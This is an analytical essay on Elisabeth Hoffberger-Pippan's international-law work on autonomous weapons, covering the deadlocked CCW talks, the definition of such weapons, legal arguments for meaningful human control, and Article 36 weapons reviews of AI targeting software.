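# Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan on international law and the regulation of autonomous weapons

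## Her career and her account of why the Geneva talks stalled

Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan is an Austrian international lawyer who studies how the law of war applies to new weapons. Since 2020 she has written mainly on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules, and in much of her work she tries to explain why.

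Hoffberger-Pippan began her career at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, where she taught and researched international law from 2015 to 2020. Her doctoral thesis, *Non-Lethal Weapons and Public International Law* (2019), examined the law on batons, electroshock weapons and tear gas. Cambridge University Press published the resulting book, *Less-Lethal Weapons under International Law*, in 2021. By then she had moved to the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, where she worked on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) and headed the project from October 2021. Her staff page at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), *Dr Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, also lists a period in 2022 as an attachée in the human rights department of the Austrian foreign ministry. In 2023 she joined PRIF, where she works on chemical and biological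 weapons as well as military AI. Her 2025 speaker profile, European Forum Alpbach's *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, lists her as a senior researcher at PRIF.

iPRAW began work in March 2017, with SWP and the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University as joint organisers. It brought together engineers, lawyers, ethicists and military analysts from several countries to advise the Geneva talks. The German Foreign Office paid for it, though iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) states that the panel's findings were not the German government's positions. The same ministry led Germany's delegation to the talks, so the panel was advising a process in which its funder had a stake. That did not stop her from criticising Berlin. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an SWP policy paper, complained that Germany still had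 no national position on AWS, and suggested that differences between the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry might be one reason.

### How the talks work

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought. It requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military targets, whatever weapon they use. States have also concluded treaties on particular weapons. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The specific bans are in protocols attached to the convention, so a binding CCW rule on autonomous weapons would probably be a new protocol.

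The CCW's members first took up the subject in informal meetings in 2014. In 2017 they passed it to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all 125 parties to the convention, though about eighty attend. States that have signed the convention without becoming full parties, such as Egypt, may also speak. The official subject is "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), a narrower term than AWS. The GGE's task is to work out elements of a "normative and operational framework". In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* ("Autonomous weapon systems and human control"), Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) described this as a preliminary stage to a binding protocol. They already thought a protocol unlikely, because the United States and Russia opposed one.

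The main product of the talks so far is a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties agreed in 2019. These affirm that international law applies in full to future weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The German Federal Foreign Office welcomed them as "the first politically binding regulations". They have no legal force, and Dahlmann and colleagues list them as non-binding. They also do not specify what a human must do for a weapon to count as being under human control, the question on which the talks later stalled.

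### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The first point of division that Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues identified in 2022 was the lack of a common definition of autonomous weapons. MANTIS, a German gun system that protects a site against incoming rockets and mortar shells, illustrates the practical effect of the rival proposals. One of its modes works without human intervention, because a person deciding on each shot would often be too slow.

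Most states in the GGE support the broad definition proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It covers any weapon that performs two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it, without human intervention. MANTIS qualifies in its automatic mode. The ICRC's definition only identifies the weapons that rules should address, so meeting it does not make MANTIS unlawful or even objectionable. China would count only systems that can modify or expand their strategic mission on their own. MANTIS cannot switch on its own from guarding a base to attacking an enemy headquarters, so it is not an autonomous weapon under China's definition.

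In 2021 France, with German support, proposed a third definition, which distinguishes fully from partially autonomous lethal weapons. A fully autonomous weapon selects its target, starts the attack without human intervention and can change its strategic mission. France and Germany would ban such weapons. A partially autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets within a framework that human operators have set, and cannot make more far-reaching decisions. France and Germany would allow these under rules. MANTIS is partially autonomous by this definition. Other states see no need for a definition and would rather settle what kind of interaction between human and machine is acceptable. They would ask who sets MANTIS up, who watches it, and whether that person can stop it.

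Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors reasonably suspected that China chose its narrow definition to escape regulation while appearing to support it. But the French-German ban depends on much the same test, a weapon's ability to rewrite its own mission. It is hard to see why a commander would want such a weapon, so a state loses very little by giving it up. Only the second half of the French-German scheme, the rules for all other autonomous weapons, makes it more than a gesture, and those rules were still to be written. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues nonetheless advised Germany to base its national position on this two-part approach. China's position may also have been moving closer to it. According to Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a review of the 2022 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI),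 China also proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest in its working paper that year.

The states that would skip the definition have a case. In a 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW asked delegates to imagine two systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. One only intercepts incoming munitions, while the other also fires back at the place they came from. Good design and continued supervision may provide enough control over the first system. With the second, someone has to know what is at the source of the enemy fire and make a legal judgement about it before the weapon fires back. A definition based only on whether a machine selects and engages targets without human intervention would put both systems in the same class. iPRAW concluded that efforts to separate "automation" from "autonomy" risked becoming a distraction, and that states should instead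 describe the minimum requirements for human control.

### Why a ban cannot name the weapon

Campaigners for a ban often have earlier treaties in mind, such as the one against cluster munitions, which are containers that scatter smaller explosives over an area. Negotiators can describe such an object in a treaty, and an inspector can open a crate and check whether the contents fit the description. Dahlmann and colleagues argued that autonomy is hard to define and inspect in this way because it is a function. It can appear in a ship, an aircraft or a gun, or be spread across a network in which no single component is "the" autonomous weapon.

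Banning the underlying technology would not help either, because techniques change and terms such as "artificial intelligence" are vague. According to an analysis on the ICRC's blog (2021), the attention to particular technologies was among the main obstacles in the talks, and defensive systems have selected and engaged targets without human intervention for decades. A treaty aimed at machine learning would not cover those older systems or whatever comes after machine learning.

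Dahlmann and colleagues added a harder case, in which an army uses one program to filter sensor data, another to rank possible targets, and an automated step to pass the top candidate to a weapon. Each part may be harmless alone, but together they can leave the human with no real decision to make. A list of forbidden devices would not cover this gradual loss of control. Dahlmann and colleagues therefore proposed regulating the military decision process itself by requiring human control. They admitted that this was a new kind of arms control with its own conceptual problems. One problem is verification, because an inspector can count launchers much more easily than check how a targeting decision was made.

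The missing definition was also part of the reason a proposal to ban LAWS failed in the German parliament, where several parties objected that nobody had defined them.

### The trouble with "lethal"

Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues also criticized the French-German proposal for covering only "lethal" systems. They argued that weapons not meant to kill can still cause great suffering to soldiers and civilians, and that nobody can draw a clear line between lethal and non-lethal weapons.

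Both points go back to her earlier research. Hoffberger-Pippan used "non-lethal" in the title of her thesis but replaced it with "less-lethal" in the book, where she calls the older term a misnomer. Rubber bullets, tear gas and Tasers can kill or seriously injure, depending on the victim's age and health and on how they are used. She also asks what makes a weapon less-lethal. One answer is that the manufacturer did not intend it to kill. Recent human rights case law points instead to the weapon's actual effects.

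Neither intent nor effects works well as the test in a treaty on autonomous weapons. If the test is intent, a manufacturer can exempt a product by declaring that it only incapacitates. If the test is effects, a government may not know whether the treaty covers a weapon until it has hurt somebody, which is too late to guide development and purchase. The book also describes a use in war that undermines the distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons. Troops could disorient enemy fighters with one weapon and shoot them with another while they were helpless. This would be illegal, but the first weapon would have contributed to the deaths without killing anyone itself.

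Boulanin reached a similar view from the technical side, noting that "lethality" describes a weapon's use and effects more than its design. MANTIS, for instance, fires at projectiles rather than people, so a strict reading of "lethal" could exclude it from the talks, although it is among the clearest examples of a machine that selects and attacks targets on its own.

The word has some merit. The moral objection to autonomous weapons is strongest when a machine decides to kill a person, and a treaty limited to that case might attract more support. But the duties of IHL apply to attacks whether or not anyone dies, so if the concern is compliance with the law, Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors have the better argument.

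### Great powers, Russia and the veto

Patient drafting might have resolved the disputes over wording, including a parallel one over whether to require human "control" or, as the United States prefers, human "judgment". Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues thought great-power rivalry was a harder obstacle to overcome. The United States, Russia and China were competing in military technology, China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and none of them had much reason to accept limits that the other two might evade. Russia was particularly hard to accommodate because it called meaningful human control indispensable but opposed any expansion of existing international law. Better definitions could not have resolved its objection to having a new rule at all.

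Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the GGE met on 7 March. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote that Russia "boycotted" the session and used it to justify the invasion, and that many delegates walked out during its closing remarks. "Boycotted" is slightly misleading, since Russia attended. In Boulanin's more detailed account, most delegations opened by condemning the invasion, and Russia responded by calling for a postponement. It complained of discrimination, among other things, because Western sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. Two days into the five-day meeting, delegates were still arguing about whether and how to hold it. The Brazilian chair then declared the session informal, so the normal rules of procedure no longer applied. States could then discuss one another's proposals, while Russia stayed largely silent except when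 Ukraine came up.

The obstruction began before the war. In 2021 Russia, with India and Cuba in particular, opposed most of a draft report, and the chair had to issue the text as a personal summary. Sixteen states, including Germany and Austria, then condemned the abuse of consensus without naming Russia. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues held that substantive differences had ruled out rapid agreement even before the invasion. But Boulanin found that by 2022 the differences had narrowed, and that most states could accept a ban on some autonomous weapons combined with limits on the rest. If he is right, the deadlock owed more to the refusal of a few states, and less to broad disagreement, than the 2022 paper suggests. Great-power rivalry does not fully explain that refusal, since Cuba took part in it.

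A few states could prevail because the GGE decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. A single delegation can block a paragraph even if seventy-nine others support it, and it need not persuade anyone or offer an alternative. The rule applies to the group's reports and recommendations, so a determined state has many chances to object, and the others can usually save a text only by cutting whatever the objector dislikes.

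At the GGE's second session of 2022, in late July, the chair's first draft contained language on limits for autonomous weapons and on the human involvement that IHL requires. Russia and Cuba, and to some extent India, criticised most of it, and little of it was left in the report that the GGE adopted. The only recommendation to survive was that states should "intensify" their consideration of the proposals in 2023. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues had predicted that the GGE would very likely "be declared a failure" after this meeting. The GGE continued, however, while states also began to pursue the issue in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of a few.

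## Why the law requires human control, and what control consists of

The 2019 guiding principles left open what a person must do to keep a weapon under human control. In a 2021 article for the *Max Planck Yearbook of United Nations Law*, Hoffberger-Pippan separated that question from whether the law requires control at all. She argued that control in the abstract is already a legal duty, derived from IHL and from the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. What an operator has to know and be able to do in practice still had to be specified.

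The separation is a problem because a state can accept the duty and then decide for itself what it means. Russia took roughly this position. According to Dahlmann and colleagues, it wanted each state to fill in the details and saw no use in universal standards. The abstract duty therefore constrains states little unless its legal basis also helps to settle its content.

### From the rules on attack to a duty of control

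Dahlmann and colleagues conceded that no treaty contains a duty of human control, although states had discussed the principle in connection with chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. They thought a lawyer could still derive the duty, at least indirectly, from three rules of IHL. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take care to spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

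Suppose an army sends a weapon to destroy an ammunition truck. If the truck has parked beside a clinic by the time the weapon arrives, somebody has to weigh the military value of destroying the ammunition against the harm to patients. If the driver has unloaded the shells and is now carrying flour, somebody has to notice that there is no longer a reason to attack. Dahlmann and colleagues argued that such legal assessments require an understanding of context that machines are incapable of, though machines can help people by collecting and preparing data.

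This argument combines a legal requirement to make the assessment with a claim about technology, dating from 2021, that a machine cannot make it. Rosert and Sauer identified the weakness of relying on such a claim in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. If the case against these weapons is that they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once people believe that they can. A duty derived in this way therefore lasts only while machines remain bad at the assessment.

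Amoroso and Tamburrini made a stronger version of this argument in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019). They pointed out that systems built with machine learning can make strange and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily detect, so human control works as a fail-safe. The human does not have to be better than the machine on average, but only to make different errors. The argument therefore still holds if the technology improves considerably, though it gets weaker as the machine's mistakes become rarer or the operator has less time to catch them.

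Hoffberger-Pippan's later work emphasizes precautions most. She alone signed the legal part of the chapter on military AI by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, where she wrote that the duty to take precautions plays a "particularly central role" for military AI. She also endorsed the view that the duty of constant care covers intelligence gathering and data management, as long as these are meant to advance combat. On this reading, the duty binds the people who assemble a target database long before a launch as well as the crew that fires, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

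### Responsibility

Many scholars fear that autonomous weapons will leave nobody accountable for an unlawful attack. Others reply that the law already covers this through command responsibility, because commanders are responsible for the lawfulness of the attacks they order, whatever weapon is used. Dahlmann and colleagues objected that it only makes sense to hold commanders responsible for effects they could foresee.

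This argument depends on whether the machine is predictable, so making machines smarter does not automatically defeat it. Armies already fire shells that miss at a known rate, and a commander can reasonably answer for a risk of known size. But a commander cannot answer for a weapon when nobody knows its failure rate where it is about to operate. That is a good reason to test weapons thoroughly and to restrict where and for how long they operate, but a weaker reason to have a person approve each shot.

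A 2018 post for the European Society of International Law (ESIL), *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, goes further and argues that responsibility requires the machine to depend on human input in real time, because criminal liability depends on intention and a court can hardly establish the operator's intention if the weapon chose the target. The International Criminal Court does generally require intent and knowledge, which makes it hard to prosecute a programmer or an operator for a target that neither of them picked. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, sees a difficulty in relying on the commander, since programmers, manufacturers and operators each know only part of what the weapon will do, and no single commander can stand in for all of them. Requiring the weapon's effects to be foreseeable makes it easier to hold the commander responsible, but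 doesn't settle the responsibility of the others.

### Dignity and the appeal to better outcomes

The remaining argument is ethical, though many lawyers regard human dignity as a legal principle too. Dahlmann and colleagues gave weight to the idea that a decision as grave as a military strike should always burden some person's conscience, and added that an attacker must not reduce the target to an arbitrary data point. Hoffberger-Pippan (2022), in *Rethinking Norms in Times of Algorithmic Decision Making*, connected this line of thought to Immanuel Kant's concept of human dignity. She observed that various states and researchers justify human control with deontological ethics, which judges an act by whether it respects duties to people, rather than with utilitarian ethics, which judges it by its results. She concluded that AI-enabled weapons cannot shatter the core tenets of international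 law and that human agency "will be preserved". That conclusion is defensible as a statement of what the law demands, but as a forecast it is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, in which she and her co-authors warned that armies might lose control gradually.

Dahlmann and colleagues accepted that a utilitarian, who would ask only whether autonomous weapons save lives, could justify violating dignity if it spared enough people. Their reply was specific to Germany, whose courts tend towards the deontological view. In 2006, for example, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because doing so would have treated the passengers as mere objects. Anyone who follows this tradition and also believes that too much automation in selecting targets violates dignity would probably have to rule out autonomous weapons for the German armed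 forces.

The argument depends mostly on the second condition. The airline passengers were innocent people in peacetime, whereas IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. Since the killing itself may be lawful, the objection has to be to how the attacker decides. In the ethics part of the 2025 chapter, Alexander Blanchard noted that the dignity argument applies however mature the technology is, and whether or not the target is a combatant. He also reported that sceptics ask why autonomous weapons should violate dignity in a way that other weapons do not. A landmine, for example, does not deliberate either. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, an essay in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, raises the possibility that more precise weapons could reduce violations of dignity, because imprecise ones have left so many people to die slowly.

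Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give a better answer in *Programmed to Obey*. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with IHL at least as well as humans do, and still find a reason for human control. IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have been lawful. An autonomous weapon that attacks whenever the law permits would fire, and an army of such weapons could turn a limited right to kill into a routine of killing everyone the law allows.

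Shany and Shereshevsky conceded that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh this, and that a machine built to show restraint would weaken their case. Their argument remains the most durable of the group because it relies on an undisputed feature of IHL rather than on what machines cannot do. But it barely applies to a system that only shoots down munitions, such as incoming mortar shells, because there is no person to spare.

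### Whether the duty already exists

A reason for human control does not on its own make that control a legal requirement. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves found it hard to identify any rule of IHL that explicitly demands such control, and hard to assert that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. They saw somewhat more support in human rights law, which protects life and dignity more directly.

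Other critics argue that the duty, if it exists, is already satisfied. According to *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, the person who activates an autonomous weapon knowing that it may attack has made a human decision to attack, perhaps a broader one than usual, and the law governs that decision like any other. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) similarly argues that a weapon that acts without supervision can extend the will of the person who deploys it, and so remain under meaningful human control.

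Both are right that autonomy does not remove the human decision. But if every knowing activation counts as control, an officer could release a weapon over a city for three days and be in control of whatever it did there, even without knowing what that would be. Dahlmann and colleagues followed the campaign group Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control", in holding that human involvement must also have a certain quality.

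Hoffberger-Pippan's other legal source, the Martens Clause, is meant for gaps of this kind. According to a history on the ICRC's blog (2017), it first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, and states put versions of it into the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. Lawyers disagree about what it can do. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons without meaningful human control would contravene both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and that states should therefore ban them in advance. Staiano (2025), in *Principles of Humanity*, claims less for the clause, using it to interpret existing rules.

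In 2009 the ICRC argued from the general principles of humanity and military necessity that soldiers must use the least harmful means available, even against people they may lawfully attack. As Shany and Shereshevsky recount, key states and commentators largely rejected this. A free-standing duty of human control would probably meet the same resistance, since several military powers oppose any new binding rule. The clause is more persuasive in the role Staiano gives it. If a lawyer is unsure how much care the duty of precautions requires of someone who launches an autonomous weapon, the principles of humanity are a reason to require more. So the duty of control is a plausible reading of existing law, but not yet a settled rule.

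### iPRAW's model of control

To describe control in practice, Dahlmann and colleagues used a model that iPRAW had developed from the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. PRIF lists a later version, iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021), among Hoffberger-Pippan's publications. In iPRAW's model, control requires at least one person who understands the situation and can intervene. According to Digital Watch's conference report *The human role in LAWS*, the iPRAW researcher Marcel Dickow explained that understanding the situation includes knowing the state of the weapon as well as its surroundings.

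Each element must be present in both the weapon's design and its use. Control by design means technical features, such as an interface that shows the operator what the weapon has detected and a link through which the operator can stop it. Control in use means procedures, such as giving the operator enough time and limiting the number of weapons they watch. Both are needed because a stop button does not help someone who is supervising forty screens, and a careful operator cannot control a weapon that accepts no commands after launch.

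How much understanding and intervention is enough depends on three contextual factors:

- the parameters of the attack, such as the type of target and the time allowed
- the environment of the target
- the interaction between human and machine

*Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes much the same three factors as widely accepted practical limits on autonomous weapons. Dahlmann and colleagues stressed that the factors depend on each other. If a weapon will search a large area for days and might harm civilians, people must supervise it closely so that they can react to events and revise their legal assessment. An army can also loosen the supervision by narrowing the target, the area or the time.

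Their example compares a weapon that shoots down missiles on the open sea with one that stops combatants from crossing a land border. The missile defence probably needs less supervision, because a fast incoming missile is easy to identify and few civilians are nearby. At the border, the person approaching may be a soldier, a refugee or a farmer, and a soldier may be trying to surrender. The border weapon might therefore need far more human involvement, even if it has better sensors.

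Dahlmann and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Germany's MANTIS guns and concluded that in many contexts the system is under sufficient human control, even in the mode without human intervention. Their model supports this conclusion only if "without human intervention" means that nobody has to act before the guns fire, and if somebody is watching and can stop them. If it means that nobody can act, the system lacks one of the two elements they required.

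Amoroso and Tamburrini avoided the ambiguity by ranking control in five levels, from a human selecting the target and starting the attack to a program doing both without further human involvement. Their default is one of the top two levels, at which a human chooses the target, and states would have to agree on any exception. They suggested that MANTIS and the Israeli Iron Dome might qualify for the fourth level, where a program selects and attacks targets but a supervising human can override it. For a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea, they wanted at least the third level, where a human must approve the target before the attack. This matches the contrast between sea and land, but makes the human's ability to stop an attack explicit.

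Even air defence can go wrong when the surroundings change. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, notes that the US Army's Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot was defending against missiles, but friendly aircraft were flying in the same sky. The words "in many contexts" are therefore important in the verdict on MANTIS, because a base with an empty sky is a different context from one next to a busy runway.

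### "Control", "judgment" and "safeguards"

According to Dahlmann and colleagues, the United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because it holds that what matters is whether the commander's intention takes effect in battle. On this view, autonomous functions may serve that intention better than direct manual intervention, which may obstruct it. The United States therefore puts more emphasis on controlling effects, which means checking what strikes have done.

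Part of this dispute is only about words. Dahlmann and colleagues pointed out that the Americans took control to mean direct, manual intervention, which iPRAW's model does not require. Germany's delegation had also said that constant physical control was not strictly necessary, as long as the operator knew enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and how the two would interact. An American commander who could meet that standard would be exercising both judgment and control. For the 2019 guiding principles, states settled on "human-machine interaction", a broader term that did not commit them to either "judgment" or "control". The ICRC kept the word "control" and specified that it requires the weapon's actions to be predictable to the user and the last human decision to be reasonably close in time and space to the weapon's effect.

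The disagreement over the emphasis on effects is substantive. Control of effects could mean only assessing the damage after a strike. That can improve the next strike, but the duty of precautions applies before and during the attack, when civilians can still be spared. If control of effects also includes predicting them and being able to stop the weapon, it comes close to iPRAW's model.

In her part of the 2025 chapter with Reinhold and Blanchard, Hoffberger-Pippan discussed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and that 52 states had endorsed. It calls for "appropriate safeguards", such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. She thought this signalled another change in vocabulary, away from "meaningful human control", and welcomed the new term because it gives more tangible guidance,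 including to engineers. Although the declaration is not binding, she suggested that endorsing it counts as state practice, which could in theory help form customary law if states also came to act out of a sense of legal obligation.

She is right that an engineer can build a safeguard more easily than "meaningful" control. But the quoted safeguards deal with failure, and a weapon that works exactly as intended can still be about to do something unlawful. In the case of the truck beside the clinic, nothing has malfunctioned, but a person should still stop the attack. The ability to intervene that iPRAW describes covers that case, while a duty to deactivate malfunctioning systems does not. Customary law also looks likely to take a long time to develop, because states that sign a text on the understanding that it is not binding give poor evidence that they feel legally bound.

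### Decision aids and the gradual loss of control

The 2021 paper's warning about a gradual loss of control also applies to software that is not a weapon. Critics object that commanders have long received filtered information, so ordinary staff work would fail a strict standard of meaningful control. Dahlmann and colleagues agreed that commanders receive filtered information but did not accept the conclusion. They wrote that technical support was acceptable as long as human understanding played a large enough role when the weapon was used.

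In the technical part of the 2025 chapter, Thomas Reinhold described The Gospel, a program used in Israel's war in Gaza that automatically combines and analyses surveillance data to preselect military targets. The program does not attack anything itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, and a treaty that covered only such weapons would not cover it. It easily meets one half of iPRAW's test for human control, because an officer can decline a proposed target. The other half is harder to meet, because an officer who knows the target only through the program's selection cannot notice what the program left out. Dahlmann and colleagues had feared this arrangement, but with the final step from the chosen target to the weapon also automated. Whether Israeli officers actually lost control depends on how long they spent on each target and what other evidence they consulted,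 which the program's design does not determine.

Speed increases the danger. Reinhold also described Convergence, an American research project that aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A person can approve a target in 20 seconds, but can hardly find out whether the truck still holds ammunition.

Shany and Shereshevsky nonetheless see an important moral difference between such aids and autonomous weapons, at least for dignity, because a human still makes the choice. But that choice is a formality if the officer approves every proposal. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence department centre in Hawaii, describes the temptation to use machine outputs for "moral insulation", because confidence scores and validation steps let leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their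 own act. It proposes reasserting the responsibility of human commanders, without prohibiting military AI. Dahlmann and colleagues would add that commanders also need the time and independent information to disagree with the machine.

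## Weapons reviews and the duties of companies

In March 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to the GGE. They wanted non-binding standards for autonomous weapons, centred on weapons reviews. A weapons review is a legal check that a state carries out before its forces use a new weapon, and a treaty already requires most states to conduct one. Private companies now do much of the work of building weapons, so Hoffberger-Pippan asked how far such reviews would apply to them.

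### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, break the protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

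Reviewers can reject a weapon or approve it with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and tell commanders about those limits. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and can ignore far-fetched misuse.

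More than 170 states are party to the protocol. The United States is not, and according to Buchan it reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it without ratification. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, write in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*, published at the West Point military academy, that American reviews are older than the protocol. They add that states have also promised to respect the law of war and not to use unlawful weapons, which implies that they should examine the weapons they buy. Pentagon directives require a legal review of every new or modified weapon.

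Many states that do have the treaty duty appear to neglect it. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, described the procedures of seven European states, New Zealand and the United States. States often keep reviews secret, so more states may conduct them than is known, and outsiders cannot judge how good the reviews are.

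iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021), published shortly before Hoffberger-Pippan took over the project, compared five countries. Germany had set up a formal procedure in 2015 and 2016. Japan said that it conducted reviews. Russia described Article 36 as customary law and said that it assessed prototypes for compliance with IHL. China had rules for testing military equipment, but the researchers found none that referred to Article 36, and some of the rules were classified.

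### When a review begins

*Taming the Lions*, which Hoffberger-Pippan and Vanessa Vohs published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in April 2023, discusses the role of companies. Vohs, a doctoral researcher at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, had also worked for iPRAW. The two identified three problems with weapons reviews, concerning when a review starts, what it covers and how long it continues.

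A hypothetical example, not theirs, illustrates all three. A firm develops targeting software with its own money and sells it to a drone maker in the same country. The drone maker installs it in an armed drone and exports the drone to a state that is party to the protocol but conducts no weapons reviews.

If a defence ministry had paid for the drone, its lawyers could have examined the design from the start, because Article 36 covers study and development. But some authors argue that the duty to review weapons at these stages doesn't apply to off-the-shelf products, which companies make without government involvement. On that view, the first review of the drone is due when the foreign buyer acquires it, and this buyer won't carry one out.

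Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs answered that states should read Article 36 together with their duty under Article 1 to ensure respect for IHL, and with their export-control laws. Before allowing the drone's export, the manufacturer's government would then have to consider whether the buyer could use it lawfully.

Buchan's interpretation of the word "study" makes this easier to defend. He argues that a state studies a weapon as soon as it scrutinises the weapon to meet another legal obligation, such as deciding on an export licence. The licence application would therefore trigger Article 36 even if the government had spent nothing on the drone. Without this interpretation the argument is weaker, because Buchan considers the duty to ensure respect much narrower than Article 36, requiring a check only before a weapon enters service and only against IHL.

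The proposal would probably work for the finished drone, which is clearly a weapon and needs an export licence in most exporting countries. It would work less well for the software. iPRAW found that export controls largely covered hardware but left gaps for intangible goods, and that it was hard to tell how far German controls covered training data. China passed an export-control law in 2020 without adopting suggestions to name source code and algorithms. If the software firm and the drone maker were in different countries, the first export would be a software sale, which the firm's government might never examine.

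### Software as a means of warfare

One company may write the algorithm, another build it into the hardware and a third complete the weapon. A reviewer who looks only at a finished drone may learn very little about how it recognises targets. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs therefore argued that the review must also cover the software while it is still in development.

Article 36 does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs turned to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Under its Rule 103, software designed or intended for a cyberattack counts as a means of cyber warfare. The two concluded that an algorithm built for an autonomous weapon is "certainly" a means of warfare, though not a weapon in itself.

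The manual is a weak basis for that certainty, because it is not a treaty and the rule concerns software for attacking in cyberspace, while the drone's software directs a physical strike. The conclusion is still right, but there are better grounds for it. Buchan reports that lawyers typically define a means of warfare as equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. The Netherlands and Switzerland also told the GGE that a review of a missile has to consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it. Software that selects a drone's targets fits both descriptions.

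In the example, reviewers would now want to know what data the software firm used, how often the program makes mistakes and how easily an enemy could fool it. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs pointed out that the firm is best placed to answer. But Article 36 binds states and gives a reviewer no power over a company, so the government would need a contract or a national law to get the information.

Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs limited the duty to software that will become an integral part of a weapon. Hoffberger-Pippan went further that October in an abstract for the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023). She expected armed forces to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, mostly to support human decisions, and wrote that Article 36 arguably covers such decision aids. She added that the legal questions depend on how the aids are designed and used, since their bearing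 on targeting ranges from direct to minimal.

Buchan takes a similar view. He would exempt software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate from review, but not The Gospel, the Israeli program that proposes targets, because it informs the choice of what to attack. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and it might not count a separate program that recommends targets as either.

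### Checks after deployment

The wording of Article 36 suggests that a review ends before the weapon enters service. But a drone whose software keeps learning may come to behave differently from the one the reviewers approved. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs wanted the GGE's members to agree on mandatory periodic checks for weapons that adapt. These checks could be lighter than a legal review and focus on how the algorithm had changed and whether it still met military and humanitarian requirements. The company that wrote the algorithm would help with them. Only a substantial change would require a full new review.

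Buchan agrees about the threshold but sees no duty to review a weapon continuously. He would require a new review if a program built to defend a state's own networks became able to pursue attackers into their networks, but not if engineers made a drone lighter to save fuel. People make those changes deliberately, but when a system changes itself, somebody has to inspect it to find out whether the change is substantial, which is a good argument for the lighter checks.

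It is still unclear what counts as substantial. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) reported that some states and experts would require a new review when a software change affects how IHL applies to the weapon. They found it debatable what this means in practice.

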